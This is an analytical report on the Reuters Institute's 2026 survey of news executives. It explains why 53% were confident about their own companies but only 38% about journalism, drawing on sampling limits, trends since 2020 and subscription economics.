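# Why news executives were more confident about their own companies than about journalism in the Reuters Institute's 2026 survey

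## The survey and its two questions about confidence

The Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism, a research centre in the University of Oxford's Department of Politics and International Relations, publishes an annual report on what the people who run news organisations expect of the year ahead. The 2026 edition, Newman's *Journalism and technology trends and predictions 2026* (2026), came out on 12 January 2026. It is also online under a slightly longer title, as the Reuters Institute's *Journalism, media, and technology trends and predictions 2026* (2026).

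In the Reuters Institute's 2026 survey of 280 news executives, 38% said they were confident about journalism's prospects in the coming year, while 53% said they were confident about their own company's business prospects. This report calls the first share "confidence in journalism" and the second "company confidence". The confidence gap is company confidence minus confidence in journalism, which was 15 percentage points in 2026. The phrase "confidence gap" goes back to the Reuters Institute's *Journalism, Media, and Technology Trends and Predictions 2020*.

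The Irish Times' *Media's to-do list for 2026 looks more daunting than ever* (2026), a column published eight days later, described the difference as expected. There are several possible reasons to expect it. The executives surveyed may work for stronger companies than most. People who lead a company may overrate its prospects. Or journalism and a news business may really face different prospects, in which case the difference would not reflect a misjudgment. Choosing between these explanations requires details of the survey that the two headline figures leave out.

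### Author and funding

Nic Newman, who wrote the report, helped found the BBC News website. He led its international coverage from 1997 to 2001 and then ran product development for the BBC's journalism sites until 2010. He has written a yearly predictions report for almost twenty years, and the 2026 report is the tenth published under the Institute's name. He also works as a consultant to news companies, which brings him into contact with the kind of executive who fills in the survey.

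Google pays for much of the work. The report is part of the Institute's Digital News Project, and its publication is supported by the Google News Initiative, the company's programme of support for the news industry. The grant covers both that project and the Digital News Report, a much larger annual study of how the public consumes news. The extension to August 2026 was worth $2.07 million, according to the Reuters Institute's *Google News Initiative, YouTube and Oxford University agree to extension of support*. A further year, to August 2027, is worth $2.16 million, according to the Institute's *Google, YouTube and Oxford University agree to extension of support*.

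The Reuters Institute reported a turnover of about £3.9 million for the academic year 2024–25. The Google News Initiative was the only funder to give more than £1 million, and YouTube, which Google owns, gave between £200,000 and £500,000. Together they provided at least 30% of the total. The Thomson Reuters Foundation, the Institute's core funder, is the only funder with a role in its governance.

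This dependence matters more for the survey's questions about Google than for the two about confidence, which don't mention any technology company. The findings are also not what a sponsor would want. Respondents expected traffic from search engines to fall by 43% over three years, and Newman attributed the latest worries to AI Overviews, the AI-written answers that Google shows above its ordinary search results.

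### Who answered

The survey was open only to people invited by the Reuters Institute. It ran online from 18 November to 20 December 2025, so all answers about 2026 are forecasts. The Institute invited people who held senior editorial, commercial or product jobs in traditional or digital-born publishing companies and had some responsibility for digital or wider media strategy.

Of the 280 people who completed the survey, 64 were editors-in-chief, 64 were chief executives or managing directors, 51 were heads of digital or innovation, and 101 held other posts. Editors-in-chief and chief executives together made up a little under half of the sample, so most of the "media leaders" in headlines about the survey held other jobs. The published figure for confidence in companies' business prospects combines the answers of managing directors, who have presumably seen the budget, with those of heads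 of innovation, who may have seen less of it.

Of the respondents, 52% worked for organisations with a background in print, 22% for digital-born brands and 19% for broadcasters. The remaining 7% or so worked for news agencies and other media. The Institute says these proportions are close to those of earlier surveys, which makes it somewhat easier to compare one year with another.

The 280 respondents came from 51 countries and territories, including Kenya, Uruguay, Vietnam and Egypt, but most were from the UK, the US or other European countries. Many of the other countries could therefore have had only a handful of respondents each, and the survey's percentages mainly reflect European and US views.

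The Institute calls its respondents a strategic sample, meaning that it chose them for their senior posts rather than at random to represent the industry, and it states that the results are "not a representative sample". With a random sample of 280, each of the two confidence figures would have a margin of error of about six points either way. That calculation does not apply here because the Institute chose whom to invite and those people chose whether to reply, and no formula gives the error from either choice. Newman does not report how many invitations went out, so nobody outside the Institute can calculate what share of people declined. He also does not report any weighting by company size or a limit of one respondent per company.

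The 53% is therefore the share of these 280 people who felt confident about their employers, not an estimate of how many news companies have good prospects. A small local publisher is also much less likely to be represented in the survey than a national newspaper group with a digital strategy department.

In the Reuters Institute's podcast about the findings, *What should we expect from journalism in 2026?* (2026), Newman described the survey's aim as learning each year what industry leaders think will happen, where they will place their "big bets" and what worries them. Surveying a list of well-placed people is still a sensible way to find that out. The percentages mislead only if somebody reads them as measurements of the whole trade.

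### What they were asked

*Journalism and Technology Trends and Predictions 2025* (Newman and Cherubini, 2025) printed the wording of both questions under its charts. The journalism question was "To what extent are you confident about journalism's prospects in the year ahead?" The company question replaced "journalism's prospects" with "your company's business prospects". For companies, the 2026 report gives only the 53% figure, without a chart or the question's wording, so the company question quoted here is the 2025 version. The 2026 report calls its figure "similar to last year's", which suggests that Newman regarded the two years' company questions as the same.

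The two questions differ in wording as well as subject. Only the company question includes the word "business", which directs executives' attention to money. When answering the journalism question, executives can consider press freedom, public trust or the quality of reporting, as well as money.

The order of the questions may matter too. In 2025 respondents saw the journalism question first and the company question right after it, so some may have answered the second by comparison with the first. There is no evidence on whether this widened or narrowed the gap.

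Both questions also covered only the next twelve months. The Irish Times wrote of executives' views on "the future" of the industry and their companies' "chances of survival", which are much broader subjects than the survey asked about. A publisher with a healthy subscription business could feel confident about 2026 while expecting to lose half its search traffic by 2029.

When asked about journalism, 38% of respondents (roughly 106 people) were confident, 44% (roughly 123) were neutral and 18% (roughly 50) were not confident. Confident respondents outnumbered those who were not confident by about two to one.

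Fewer than one respondent in five was pessimistic about journalism in the sense of expecting things to go badly, although The Irish Times called media executives "generally pessimistic" about the industry as a whole. That description has some basis, since 62% of the news leaders surveyed did not say they were confident about journalism, and the share who did had fallen by 22 points in four years. But confidence can fall because people move from "confident" to "neutral", which could mean that they expected an average year, expected good and bad in equal measure, or had no idea. Newman found uncertainty about the effects of AI to be one of the main themes of the written comments, which suggests that at least some of the neutral respondents had no idea what to expect. "Unsure" would therefore describe the 2026 sample better than "pessimistic".

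The 2026 report gives no such breakdown for companies. The other 47% of respondents were either neutral or not confident, and Newman says only that "a significant number" of executives were not confident about their business prospects. The year before, 56% were confident about their companies, 32% were neutral and 12% were not confident. If the 2026 answers split similarly, most of the executives outside the 53% were neutral and few expected a bad year for their firm.

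The three broad groups also don't show how strongly people felt. In 2020 the Reuters Institute combined "confident" and "very confident" answers, so its scale had finer steps than the published totals. If it did the same in 2026, some of the gap may come from people who were mildly confident about their company and neutral about journalism, a single step apart, and some may come from people whose two answers were at opposite ends of the scale.

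### What a 15-point gap says about individuals

The two percentages are totals for the whole sample, and many different combinations of individual answers would produce them. They therefore do not show that the typical executive was confident about their own company and pessimistic about journalism.

Suppose that all 280 people answered both questions and that *b* per cent were confident about both their company and journalism. Then 53 − *b* per cent were confident only about their company, and 38 − *b* per cent only about journalism. The first group is larger by 15 percentage points whatever the value of *b*, so the confidence gap measures how far the first group outnumbers the second, but not how large either group is.

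The overlap *b* can be at most 38%, because only 38% were confident about journalism. At that maximum, 15% of the sample, about 42 people, were confident only about their company. (Rounding in the published percentages allows anything from 40 to 44.) The overlap could in principle be zero, since 38 and 53 add up to less than 100. In that case all 53%, about 148 people, were confident about their company but not about journalism. The table shows these two extremes and a middle case in which the answers to the two questions were independent.

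| Share of respondents confident about | Largest possible overlap | Answers unrelated | No overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 38% | 20% | 0% |
| Their company only | 15% | 33% | 53% |
| Journalism only | 0% | 18% | 38% |
| Neither | 47% | 29% | 9% |

The right-hand column is arithmetically possible but hard to believe, because it would require everyone who was confident about journalism to lack confidence in their own news company. The two answers probably went together to some degree, since a good year for journalism ought to help the firms that sell it, and an optimistic person will tend to give the more confident answer to both questions. If so, the share who were confident about their company alone lies somewhere between 15% and 33%, or between about 42 and 92 people. The 15% minimum comes from subtraction, but the 33% maximum depends on this assumption about how executives think.

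At most 85% of respondents could have been confident about both journalism and their own companies, or about neither. In that case, the whole gap would come from the other 15%, about one executive in seven. An explanation of the gap has to account for at least that many people, and it may not have to account for many more.

In this calculation, "not confident about journalism" includes both the 44% who were neutral and the 18% who said they lacked confidence. At most 18% of the sample, about 50 people, could have been confident about their company while having low confidence in journalism. Possibly nobody was, because the 42 or more people who were confident about their company but not about journalism could all have been neutral about journalism.

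Some participants skipped questions, so these numbers may be slightly off. The Institute says over 90% of participants answered most questions, and 268 of the 280 answered the one about search traffic. If a dozen people skipped one of the confidence questions, the minimum of 42 could be off by about 12.

A cross-tabulation, which sorts respondents by both answers at once, would replace all these bounds with a single figure. One cell would hold the people who were confident about their company and neutral about journalism, and another those who were confident about both. Newman's report has the two totals but no such table. The 2020 edition also gave a separate company figure for public service broadcasters, whose confidence was well below the average, but did not include their answers about journalism. The Institute collected both answers from the same people in one questionnaire, so it should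 be able to produce the table from data it already has.

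## Confidence since 2020, and whether 2026 was gloomier

The Irish Times called the 2026 report "even more downbeat than some of its predecessors". The Reuters Institute has asked news executives about journalism and their own companies for several years, so the 2026 results can be compared with earlier ones. Executives' confidence in journalism was lower in 2026 than in any other year since 2020 for which there is a figure, but their confidence in their own companies was lower in 2023 and 2024.

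The table shows the share of respondents who were confident, listed by the year they were asked about. The Institute collects the answers late in the previous year, so the 2020 figures date from December 2019 and are the only ones from before the pandemic.

| Year ahead | Respondents | Countries | Confidence in journalism | Company confidence | Confidence gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 233 | 32 | 46% | 73% | 27 |
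| 2021 | 234 | 43 | 53% | 73% | 20 |
| 2022 | 246 | over 50 | 60% | 75% | 15 |
| 2023 | – | – | – | 44% | – |
| 2024 | 314 | 56 | 47% | 48% | 1 |
| 2025 | 326 | 51 | 41% | 56% | 15 |
| 2026 | 280 | 51 | 38% | 53% | 15 |

The 2021 figures come from Tobitt's *Media trends survey* (2021), an article in the trade publication Press Gazette. Most of the others come from the Institute's own reports, but three entries need explanation.

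### Three uncertain entries

*Journalism, Media, and Technology Trends and Predictions 2024* (Newman, 2024) reported confidence in journalism in its summary and opening chapter, but gave no figure for company confidence there or in its chapter on the news business. A year later, Newman and Cherubini described the 56% company confidence for 2025 as "a significant jump on last year's figure" without giving the earlier figure. *News media trends for 2025* (Tobitt, 2025) reported that company confidence rose from 44% in 2023 to 48% in 2024 and 56% in 2025.

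The 48% figure is believable because a rise of eight points fits the description of a jump. *News media trends for 2024* (Maher and Ponsford, 2024), published in Press Gazette at the time, also supports it, reporting that less than half of news leaders were confident about their companies for the second year running.

The 2023 figure for confidence in journalism is missing. The summary and opening chapter of the Reuters Institute's *Journalism, media, and technology trends and predictions 2023* (2023) give only confidence in companies, with 44% of respondents confident, 37% uncertain and 19% expressing low confidence. The Institute probably has the journalism figure, because Newman said of that question in the Reuters Institute's *Our podcast* (2025), "this is a question we ask every year". The figure may not fall between the 60% of 2022 and the 47% of 2024, since company confidence dropped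 sharply in 2023 and then partly recovered, and confidence in journalism may have done the same.

The Reuters Institute's *Journalism, media, and technology trends and predictions 2022* (2022) gives two figures for company confidence. In the summary, 75% of respondents are confident about their company's prospects, while in the first chapter, 73% of publishers are optimistic about the year ahead. The 73% may be an error, since it was also the result in both previous years. The table uses 75%. With 73%, the gap for 2022 would be 13 points.

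### The gap almost closed in 2024

The gap between executives' confidence in their own companies and their confidence in journalism was 15 points in both 2025 and 2026, but it had varied widely in earlier surveys. Between 2020 and 2022 it narrowed from 27 points to 15, because confidence in journalism rose by 14 points while company confidence barely moved. In 2024 it was one point. It returned to 15 in 2025, when company confidence rose by eight points and confidence in journalism fell by six. Any explanation of the gap therefore has to allow for 2024, when executives were about as likely to be confident about journalism as about their own companies.

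Executives' worries suggest a reason. For 2024, Newman listed rising costs, falling advertising revenue, slower subscription growth, and legal and physical harassment among their concerns about journalism. Apart from the harassment, these are financial problems that a single company could also have. Business conditions were also poor. The US media industry, including companies outside news, had lost around 20,000 jobs in 2023, about six times as many as in the year before.

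For 2025, Newman and Cherubini reported mainly political concerns about journalism, including polarisation, attacks on the press and media capture (control of news outlets by governments or their allies). Yet many publishers expected the chaos of a second Trump presidency to help their business by bringing them more traffic. Others pointed to growing online subscriptions, or hoped that a flood of unreliable AI-generated material would send readers back to news brands they trusted.

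This account is based on reading the written comments, not counting them. It fits the figures but can't show how many people changed their answer for each reason.

### The choice of starting year

In the Reuters Institute's 2026 report, Newman compared confidence in journalism with 2022, but compared executives' confidence in their own companies only with 2025. Both had fallen by 22 points since 2022 and by three points since 2025. Swapping the comparison years would make company confidence seem to have fallen steeply and confidence in journalism seem steady.

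| 2026 compared with | Confidence in journalism (points) | Company confidence (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | −8 | −20 |
| 2021 | −15 | −20 |
| 2022 | −22 | −22 |
| 2023 | – | +9 |
| 2024 | −9 | +5 |
| 2025 | −3 | −3 |

The fall in confidence in journalism is largest when measured from 2022. Confidence had risen during the pandemic, from 46% to 53% and then to 60%. The rise surprised Newman, who said in the Reuters Institute's *Our podcast* episode about the 2021 survey that he had expected "a huge amount of gloom and doom". He thought the crisis had removed some barriers to change inside news organisations and had convinced executives that people were coming back to journalism. Tobitt reported that audiences had reached record levels, and that 68% of respondents expected worries about misinformation to strengthen journalism, while 22% expected them to weaken it.

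Publishers' revenue had also improved by the end of 2021. In the Reuters Institute's survey for 2022, 59% of respondents said their revenue had grown over the past year, and only 8% said things had got worse. Advertisers had followed shoppers online. Digital advertising grew by 30% in 2021, its fastest rate ever, according to GroupM, a company that buys advertising space. Subscription income also rose. Although 54% of respondents reported static or falling traffic to their sites, this did little to reduce their confidence.

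Then Russia invaded Ukraine, and energy prices and inflation rose. Advertisers pulled back, households spent less, and the price of paper doubled for some publishers. Company confidence fell from 75% to 44%, by far the largest change between consecutive surveys for either question. The Reuters Institute remarked that few people had predicted the invasion a year earlier, so the 2022 figures record how executives felt at the end of an unusually good year, before the shock.

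This makes 2022 an unusually high starting point for journalism, but the choice of starting year matters much less for companies. Company confidence was already 73% before the pandemic and stayed within two points of that level until the 2022 survey. Its fall to 53% is therefore 20 to 22 points whether measured from 2020, 2021 or 2022, while the fall for journalism ranges from 8 to 22 points. This makes the long-run decline in company confidence the more robust finding, although the 2026 report stresses only the decline for journalism. The gap was narrower in 2026 than in 2020 because company confidence had fallen further than confidence in journalism.

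Company confidence fell sharply in a single year and has since recovered by nine points, whereas confidence in journalism has fallen in every survey since 2022 for which there is a figure. It had dropped 13 points by the 2024 survey, then fell another six in 2025 and three in 2026, a total of 22.

That sequence weakens The Irish Times's explanation, which attributed much of the gloom to AI. More than half of the fall in confidence had already happened by the 2024 survey, which took place in late 2023, when Google's AI-written search answers were still an experiment. Fear of AI may have played some part even then, because executives knew that more disruption was coming, but costs and advertising were more immediate problems.

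The share of respondents who were confident in journalism fell by 22 points between 2022 and 2026, while the neutral share rose by 14 points and the share who were not confident rose by only eight.

### How much of the change could be chance

Even if nobody's opinion changes, two random samples of the same population will give slightly different results. The standard error measures the typical size of such chance differences. For two separate samples it is the square root of p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂, where p₁ and p₂ are the shares of confident respondents and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of people who answered. For confidence in journalism in 2025 and 2026, with 325 and 280 respondents, this gives:

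√(0.41 × 0.59 / 325 + 0.38 × 0.62 / 280) ≈ 0.040, or 4 percentage points.

The three-point difference is smaller than one standard error. If confidence had not changed, two random samples of these sizes would still differ by three points or more, in either direction, almost half the time. Statisticians usually want a difference of about two standard errors, here eight points, before they treat it as more than chance. The fall from 60% to 38% is well above that threshold, at about five times its standard error of 4.3 points.

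The threshold for any pair of years in the table is between eight and nine points. By that standard, confidence in journalism was clearly lower in 2026 than in 2021 and 2022, and lower than in 2024 by just enough to count. It was not distinguishable from 2025. The 2026 figure is the lowest in the series, but its eight-point difference from the pre-pandemic level in 2020 falls slightly short of the threshold because one of the two samples has only 233 people.

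Company confidence in 2026 was far below its level in 2020, 2021 and 2022. It was nine points higher than in 2023, a difference that just passes the test whether the 2023 survey had 250 respondents or 300. The differences from 2024 and 2025 are too small to pass.

The closing of the gap in 2024 looks real by the same kind of calculation. The gap was 14 points wider in 2026 than in 2024, and the standard error of that change is at most about six points. (This assumes that people who were confident about their company were at least as likely as others to be confident about journalism.)

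The Institute's samples are not random, and changes in who takes part can also affect the results. In 2025, 128 of the 326 respondents (39%) were editors-in-chief or chief executives. In 2026 there were again 128, but out of 280 respondents (46%). If people in these top jobs differ in confidence from heads of digital, that shift could explain part of a three-point change.

The mix of companies has also shifted over a longer period. Broadcasters made up 26% of the Reuters Institute's sample for 2020 and 19% for 2026, while digital-born brands rose from 14% to 22%. Public service broadcasters had unusually low confidence in 2020, so having fewer broadcasters in the sample should, if anything, have raised company confidence, but it fell by 20 points.

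The choice of countries surveyed may matter more for confidence in journalism. In 2022 the Reuters Institute found that this confidence was lower in countries with polarised politics, weak economies or attacks on journalists. Adding respondents from such countries would lower the overall figure even if nobody became gloomier. But confidence in journalism rose between 2020 and 2022, while the survey grew from 32 countries to more than 50. The number of countries has changed little since then, so the later fall must have other causes, unless the share of respondents from each country changed a great deal.

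However, if many of the same people reply every year, their answers will vary less by chance than those of two separate samples, so a small change would be stronger evidence of a real shift than the calculation implies.

### How the press described the trend

By these figures, The Irish Times was right, largely because it limited its comparison to "some of its predecessors". Executives were less confident about both journalism and their own companies in 2026 than in 2020, 2021 or 2022, although the difference from 2020 is uncertain for journalism. The Irish Times also correctly reported that the 22-point fall in confidence in journalism took place over four years, but it did not mention that company confidence had fallen just as far.

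In its blog post *The State of the News Industry in 2026, Explained in 7 Graphs* (2026), Twipe, a technology supplier to publishers, described the 2026 predictions as "more subdued" than those in previous reports. That is hard to reconcile with the 2023 report, which opened with inflation and squeezed household budgets, and in which even the optimists expected layoffs and other cuts.

MediaPost's *The Plight Of Publishers*, a commentary for the advertising trade, put confidence in journalism at 38%, "down from 60% in 2025", but the 60% figure is from 2022. The 2025 figure was 41%, so confidence fell by three points in a year, not 22. MediaPost's error would also mean that executives were more confident about journalism than about their own companies in 2025, when 56% were confident about their companies.

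Coverage of the 2024 survey mixed up the two questions. *Publishers pivot towards direct audiences and WhatsApp as tough 2024 looms* (2024), from the publishers' trade association FIPP, reported that less than half of respondents were confident about journalism "for the second year running". But the 2023 report's headline figure, 44%, was for confidence in respondents' own companies. FIPP's statement would be true only if the missing journalism figure for 2023 was also below 50%.

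Maher and Ponsford used the same phrase about companies, correctly, but then illustrated it with the 47% for journalism, which they called broadly in line with the year before. Barrett Media's *47% of Media Leaders ‘Confident About Journalism’s Prospects in Year Ahead’* compared the 47% with company figures, 44% for 2023 and 75% for 2022, and concluded that optimism was up slightly. Confidence in journalism had in fact fallen from 60% in 2022 to 47%.

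The Institute made this mistake easy by leading with company confidence in January 2023 and confidence in journalism in January 2024, in otherwise similar sentences. In one chart title for 2024, Newman described half of respondents as confident "about the year ahead", without mentioning journalism. A journalist comparing the two years' summaries would have found two percentages that seemed to come from the same question.

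The executives' 38% also can't be called an all-time low, because the series in the table starts in 2020 and lacks a figure for 2023. The Jerusalem Post used that phrase in 2026 for a different Reuters Institute result, the public's trust in news, which had dropped to 37%. The University of Oxford's *Trust in news is at a ten-year low* described the same result more cautiously. The 37% comes from the Digital News Report, an online survey of almost 100,000 people in 48 markets, and its closeness to the executives' 38% is a coincidence.

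## The explanation that the publishers surveyed are stronger than the industry

If the Reuters Institute's respondents mostly work for healthy companies, they can be right both to feel confident about their own firms and to doubt journalism as a whole. Newman leans towards this explanation. He wrote in the institute's 2026 report that upmarket subscription publishers with many readers who come straight to their site or app could see a path to long-term profit, while publishers that still depended on advertising and print feared sharp falls in revenue. A small number of publishers, mostly subscription-based and especially in Northern Europe and North America, reported doing better than ever.

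The Reuters Institute's *Journalism, media, and technology trends and predictions 2025* gave a similar explanation the year before. Newman and Cherubini wrote that many of the 56% of respondents who were confident about their companies represented "richer subscription-based publishers" in Northern Europe or the US.

On the Reuters Institute's podcast about the 2026 survey, Newman barely explained the gap. When the host, Mitali Mukherjee, asked how confident news leaders were about journalism, he gave the 38% figure and added that some respondents felt confident about their own business prospects. He then listed uncertainty about AI, the distance between news brands and younger audiences, and attacks by politicians. These are reasons to worry about journalism, but they don't explain why executives would be confident about their own companies.

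Newman came closer at the end, when Mukherjee asked who was best placed to thrive. He named organisations with strong direct audiences and large groups, many of them in Northern Europe, that own several brands. He also thought that small, cheap operations such as hyperlocal websites could do well, and that the companies in trouble were those in the middle with nothing distinctive to offer and no plan. This division differs slightly from the one between subscriptions and advertising, since a hyperlocal site could live on local advertising. But in both cases some publishers are doing well while others struggle, and the explanation works if the survey overrepresents those doing well.

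### An example with 100 publishers

Suppose a country has 100 publishers and 30 of them are growing. A researcher surveys 40 publishers, which happen to include 21 of the growing ones.

| | Growing | Not growing | Share growing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surveyed | 21 | 19 | 52.5% |
| Not surveyed | 9 | 51 | 15% |
| All publishers | 30 | 70 | 30% |

If only the 21 executives at growing publishers are confident about their companies, company confidence among the 40 surveyed is 52.5%, almost exactly the Institute's figure. Those 21 are right about their own companies, and all 40 would be right to doubt the industry, because 70 of its 100 publishers are not growing.

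If all 40 did doubt journalism's prospects, confidence in journalism would be zero and the gap would be 52.5 points, far wider than the real one. The example matches the 2026 survey if 15 of the 21 are also confident about journalism, perhaps because they expect other publishers to catch up. Confidence in journalism is then 37.5% and the gap is 15 points. The whole gap comes from the other six, who run growing companies and know that most of their competitors are not growing.

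The researcher in this example reached 70% of the growing publishers but only 27% of the rest, so a growing publisher was about 2.6 times as likely to take part. If a share *g* of the industry is growing and a growing publisher is *r* times as likely to take part as any other, growing publishers make up *rg* / (*rg* + 1 − *g*) of those surveyed. If 30% of the industry were growing and growing publishers were twice as likely to take part, they would make up 46% of those surveyed.

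The way the sample was selected pushes *r* above 1, but by an unknown amount, so it is unclear whether 2.6 is plausible. The Institute's focus on strategy posts favours larger publishers, and executives in the middle of redundancies may be less likely to respond. The sample is also subject to survivor selection, because only publishers that are still operating can be asked. A newspaper that closed in October can't answer a survey in November. The Irish Times applied the same idea to leaders, arguing that those who think they are doomed do not last long.

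### How reader revenue protects a publisher

A site funded by advertising earns money when somebody opens a page, so it loses income with every visitor that Google stops sending. Subscribers pay the same whether they read ten articles a month or none, and many of them arrive through an app, a newsletter or the homepage.

The difference can be large. If search traffic fell by 40% and advertising income fell in line with visits, a publisher that gets 80% of its revenue from advertising and 50% of its visits from search would lose 16% of its revenue (0.8 × 0.5 × 0.4). A publisher that gets 20% of its revenue from advertising and 20% of its visits from search would lose less than 2% (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.4).

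A publisher with loyal subscribers can also charge them more. Digiday's *In Graphic Detail* reported that Bloomberg raised its annual subscription from $299 in 2024 to $399 in 2025, and The New York Times raised its bundle price from $25 to $30. In the 2026 survey, a fifth of publishers, mainly upmarket ones, also expected substantial licensing revenue from AI companies, while another fifth, mostly local publishers, public broadcasters and those in smaller countries, expected none.

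Reader revenue has its own risks, though. In 2024, The Washington Post lost about 300,000 digital subscribers, more than 12% of its total, in under two weeks after its owner, Jeff Bezos, stopped the paper from endorsing Kamala Harris. Advertising income rarely disappears that quickly because of one editorial decision.

The protection is also better for existing income than for growth, because new subscribers are often people who first came through a search or a shared link. According to Nation Thailand's *Social media overtakes news websites as AI reshapes global media*, an article about the Digital News Report 2026, publishers now have fewer opportunities to turn general audiences into subscribers. Among people who pay for news, 81% said an important reason was content they couldn't easily find elsewhere. That favours specialist and upmarket titles over general news titles.

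### Who has the subscribers

Press Gazette's ranking of English-language publishers with at least 100,000 paying digital subscribers gives some idea of how unevenly this income is spread. *At least 62 English language news publishers now have 100k+ online subs* (Tobitt, 2026) counted about 54 million subscriptions. The New York Times had 12.21 million of them (23%) and The Wall Street Journal had 4.29 million, which together made up about three in ten. The New York Times has continued to grow and had 13.76 million subscribers, including print, by the third quarter of 2026, according to *The New York Times stays on track to reach 15 million subscribers* (Owen, 2026).

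Digital subscriber numbers are much smaller further down the market. Reach, a large British newspaper group, had 15,000 digital subscribers at the end of 2025, just over a month after it introduced its first paywall. USA Today Co, which owns many American regional papers, lost 30% of its digital subscribers in 2025 after it cut back on heavy discounts, although the average remaining subscriber paid 27% more.

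Even The New York Times's subscriber total, the largest, overstates the demand for news. Just over a third of its digital subscribers don't pay for its core news product, and have bought games, recipes, sports coverage or product recommendations instead.

The same ranking also contains evidence against the idea of a tiny elite. It had only 24 entries in 2020, and The Irish Times Group, with 150,000 subscribers including print, was among the new entrants in 2026. The New York Times's share fell slightly over the past year because its subscriptions grew by 13% while the total grew by 21%. Tobitt warns that some of the figures are old and that publishers count in different ways. The ranking also leaves out almost all publishers in Norwegian, Swedish, Danish or Finnish, including many of the Northern European publishers that Newman has in mind.

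Doubts about the wider industry also have a solid basis. *World Press Trends Outlook 2025-2026* (Radcliffe, Nel and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates from the accountancy firm PwC that the revenue of daily newspapers worldwide fell from $86.2 billion in 2020 to $75.4 billion in 2025, a drop of about 12.5%. Given that decline, an executive whose own subscriptions are growing can reasonably feel less sure about everyone else. The industry total doesn't show what share of publishers are growing, however, so it can't replace the invented 30% with a real number.

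Publishers also can't all copy the successful ones. François Nel, a co-author of that report, said in an interview with Henriksson (2026), *‘Confidence born of adaptation’*, that only around 10% of people worldwide pay for news and that there isn't enough reader revenue to fund everybody. Newman expects competition for subscribers to get tougher as broadcasters such as Sky and CNN start selling their own subscriptions. An executive may therefore expect their company to do well partly at the expense of other publishers, which would justify confidence in the company but not in the industry.

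### The missing breakdown

All this makes Newman's reading plausible, but it can't be tested with the results published in the 2026 report, which don't break down company confidence by business model. The evidence for a link between subscriptions and confidence comes from his summary and respondents' written comments.

The 2025 remark about richer subscription publishers is weaker evidence than it looks, because Newman and Cherubini did not report whether respondents from these publishers were more likely to be confident than the others. Most respondents come from Europe or the US, so people from such publishers may be common among the confident only because they are common in the sample. If they made up 60% of the whole sample, they would also make up about 60% of the confident respondents even if business model made no difference.

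Having a subscription strategy is clearly not enough to make executives confident about their companies. In the 2026 survey, 76% of publishers named subscription and membership as a revenue focus, but only 53% of respondents were confident about their company. If roughly the same people answered both questions, at least 23% were focusing on subscriptions without feeling confident, or three in ten of those with such a strategy. The explanation therefore has to be about publishers whose subscriptions are already working, which is presumably why Newman wrote "upmarket" and mentioned direct traffic.

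His "small number" of publishers doing better than ever can't account for everyone who was confident about their company. But they might account for much of the gap between confidence in companies and confidence in journalism, because that gap may come from as few as 42 people.

Executives at public service broadcasters reported low confidence in their own organisations in the survey for 2020, which suggests that confidence varies with how an organisation is funded. Comparing subscription publishers with those that depend on advertising and print would be a much better test. If Newman is right, executives at the advertising and print publishers, the weaker group, should be no more confident about their company than about journalism, and probably less. If they too were more confident about their company, the strength of the publishers surveyed could not be the whole explanation.

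### A survey with more publishers from poorer countries

A survey reported by Radcliffe and colleagues provides a partial check on this explanation. In the summer of 2025, WAN-IFRA, the World Association of News Publishers, surveyed 172 senior people in 66 countries. About half worked in developing economies, a far larger share than in the Institute's sample, yet 62.9% of those surveyed were optimistic about their company's prospects over the next 12 months.

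WAN-IFRA's 62.9% is higher than the Institute's 53%, but the two figures aren't directly comparable. WAN-IFRA's published answers are split between 62.9% and 37.1%, with no neutral group, whereas about a third of the Institute's respondents were neutral about their companies in 2025. The closing summary of WAN-IFRA's report describes the result as confidence in "the future of the industry", although the question was about the respondent's own company. A reader who took that description literally might conclude that publishers were as confident about the industry as about themselves.

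The results fit poorly with the part of Newman's reading that concerns rich countries and subscriptions, because they show that a publisher can expect growth without upmarket subscribers. Publishers in developing countries expected their revenue to grow by 24.8%, compared with 7.8% in developed countries. Yet they expected readers to provide only 13.6% of their revenue, while publishers in developed countries expected 48.3%. Nel's explanation is that many publishers in developing countries still have new audiences to reach and never took on the heavy fixed costs of print.

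These are forecasts of growth, though, not shares of people who felt optimistic. They may also include inflation, which has been high in Argentina and Nigeria, two of the countries surveyed. A publisher there could expect a large rise in revenue and still be worse off.

There is better evidence for the broader idea that such surveys reach unusually strong publishers. Nel told Henriksson that WAN-IFRA's respondents were a "self-selected group" of executives who were active in its network and keen to compare themselves with others. Press Gazette counted more than 3,000 journalism job cuts in the UK and US in 2025, while 40.7% of WAN-IFRA's respondents said their organisation had added staff over the previous year and about 30% said it had cut them. The comparison is rough, because one figure counts jobs in two countries and the other counts organisations in 66, and Press Gazette's total does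 not subtract new hires. But we would expect this contrast if the people who answer these surveys work for better-than-average companies. Two optimistic surveys may both have this bias, so they are not independent evidence of a healthy industry.

### The fall in company confidence after 2022

The explanation accounts least well for changes over time. Company confidence fell from 75% in the survey for 2022 to 44% a year later. If the Institute surveys similar publishers every year, their advantage over the rest of the industry should raise company confidence every year, so it cannot by itself explain the 31-point drop. A change in who was surveyed could have caused the drop only if many strong publishers had left the sample within a year.

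It is much more likely that the same kinds of publisher became less confident. Confidence moved similarly in WAN-IFRA's surveys. The South African trade site Bizcommunity reported that 55% of executives in an earlier edition were optimistic about the next 12 months, after most had been pessimistic the year before. The figure then rose to 61% in 2024 and 62.9% in 2025. Radcliffe and colleagues describe 2025 as the third consecutive year of improvement, which puts the low point in 2022, when the Institute's respondents were also losing confidence. A shock to both groups, such as the rise in energy and paper prices, fits this better than anything peculiar to the Institute's invitation list.

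Newman's reading can be adapted to explain the fall in company confidence from 75% to 44%, but this treats the 75% as exceptional, and confidence was almost as high before the pandemic. After the advertising boom of 2021, even publishers without many subscribers had reason to feel confident about 2022. When the boom ended and costs rose, those publishers would have lost confidence first, leaving the stronger subscription businesses as the 44% who were still confident. The figures since 2022 would then show roughly how many respondents work for resilient companies.

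The survey for 2024 is even harder to explain this way, because the gap almost vanished that year and there is no sign that the Institute had surveyed a weaker set of publishers. High costs may have temporarily removed the stronger companies' advantage. Growing subscriptions may then have helped company confidence recover in the survey for 2025. Press Gazette's subscription total rose from 30.5 million in December 2023 to 44.7 million in February 2025, though no doubt partly because more publishers joined the list. But the gap also reopened because confidence in journalism fell, mainly over political worries. Those worries could have widened the gap even if the publishers surveyed had been no stronger than the rest of the industry.

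## The explanation that leaders favour their own firm's chances

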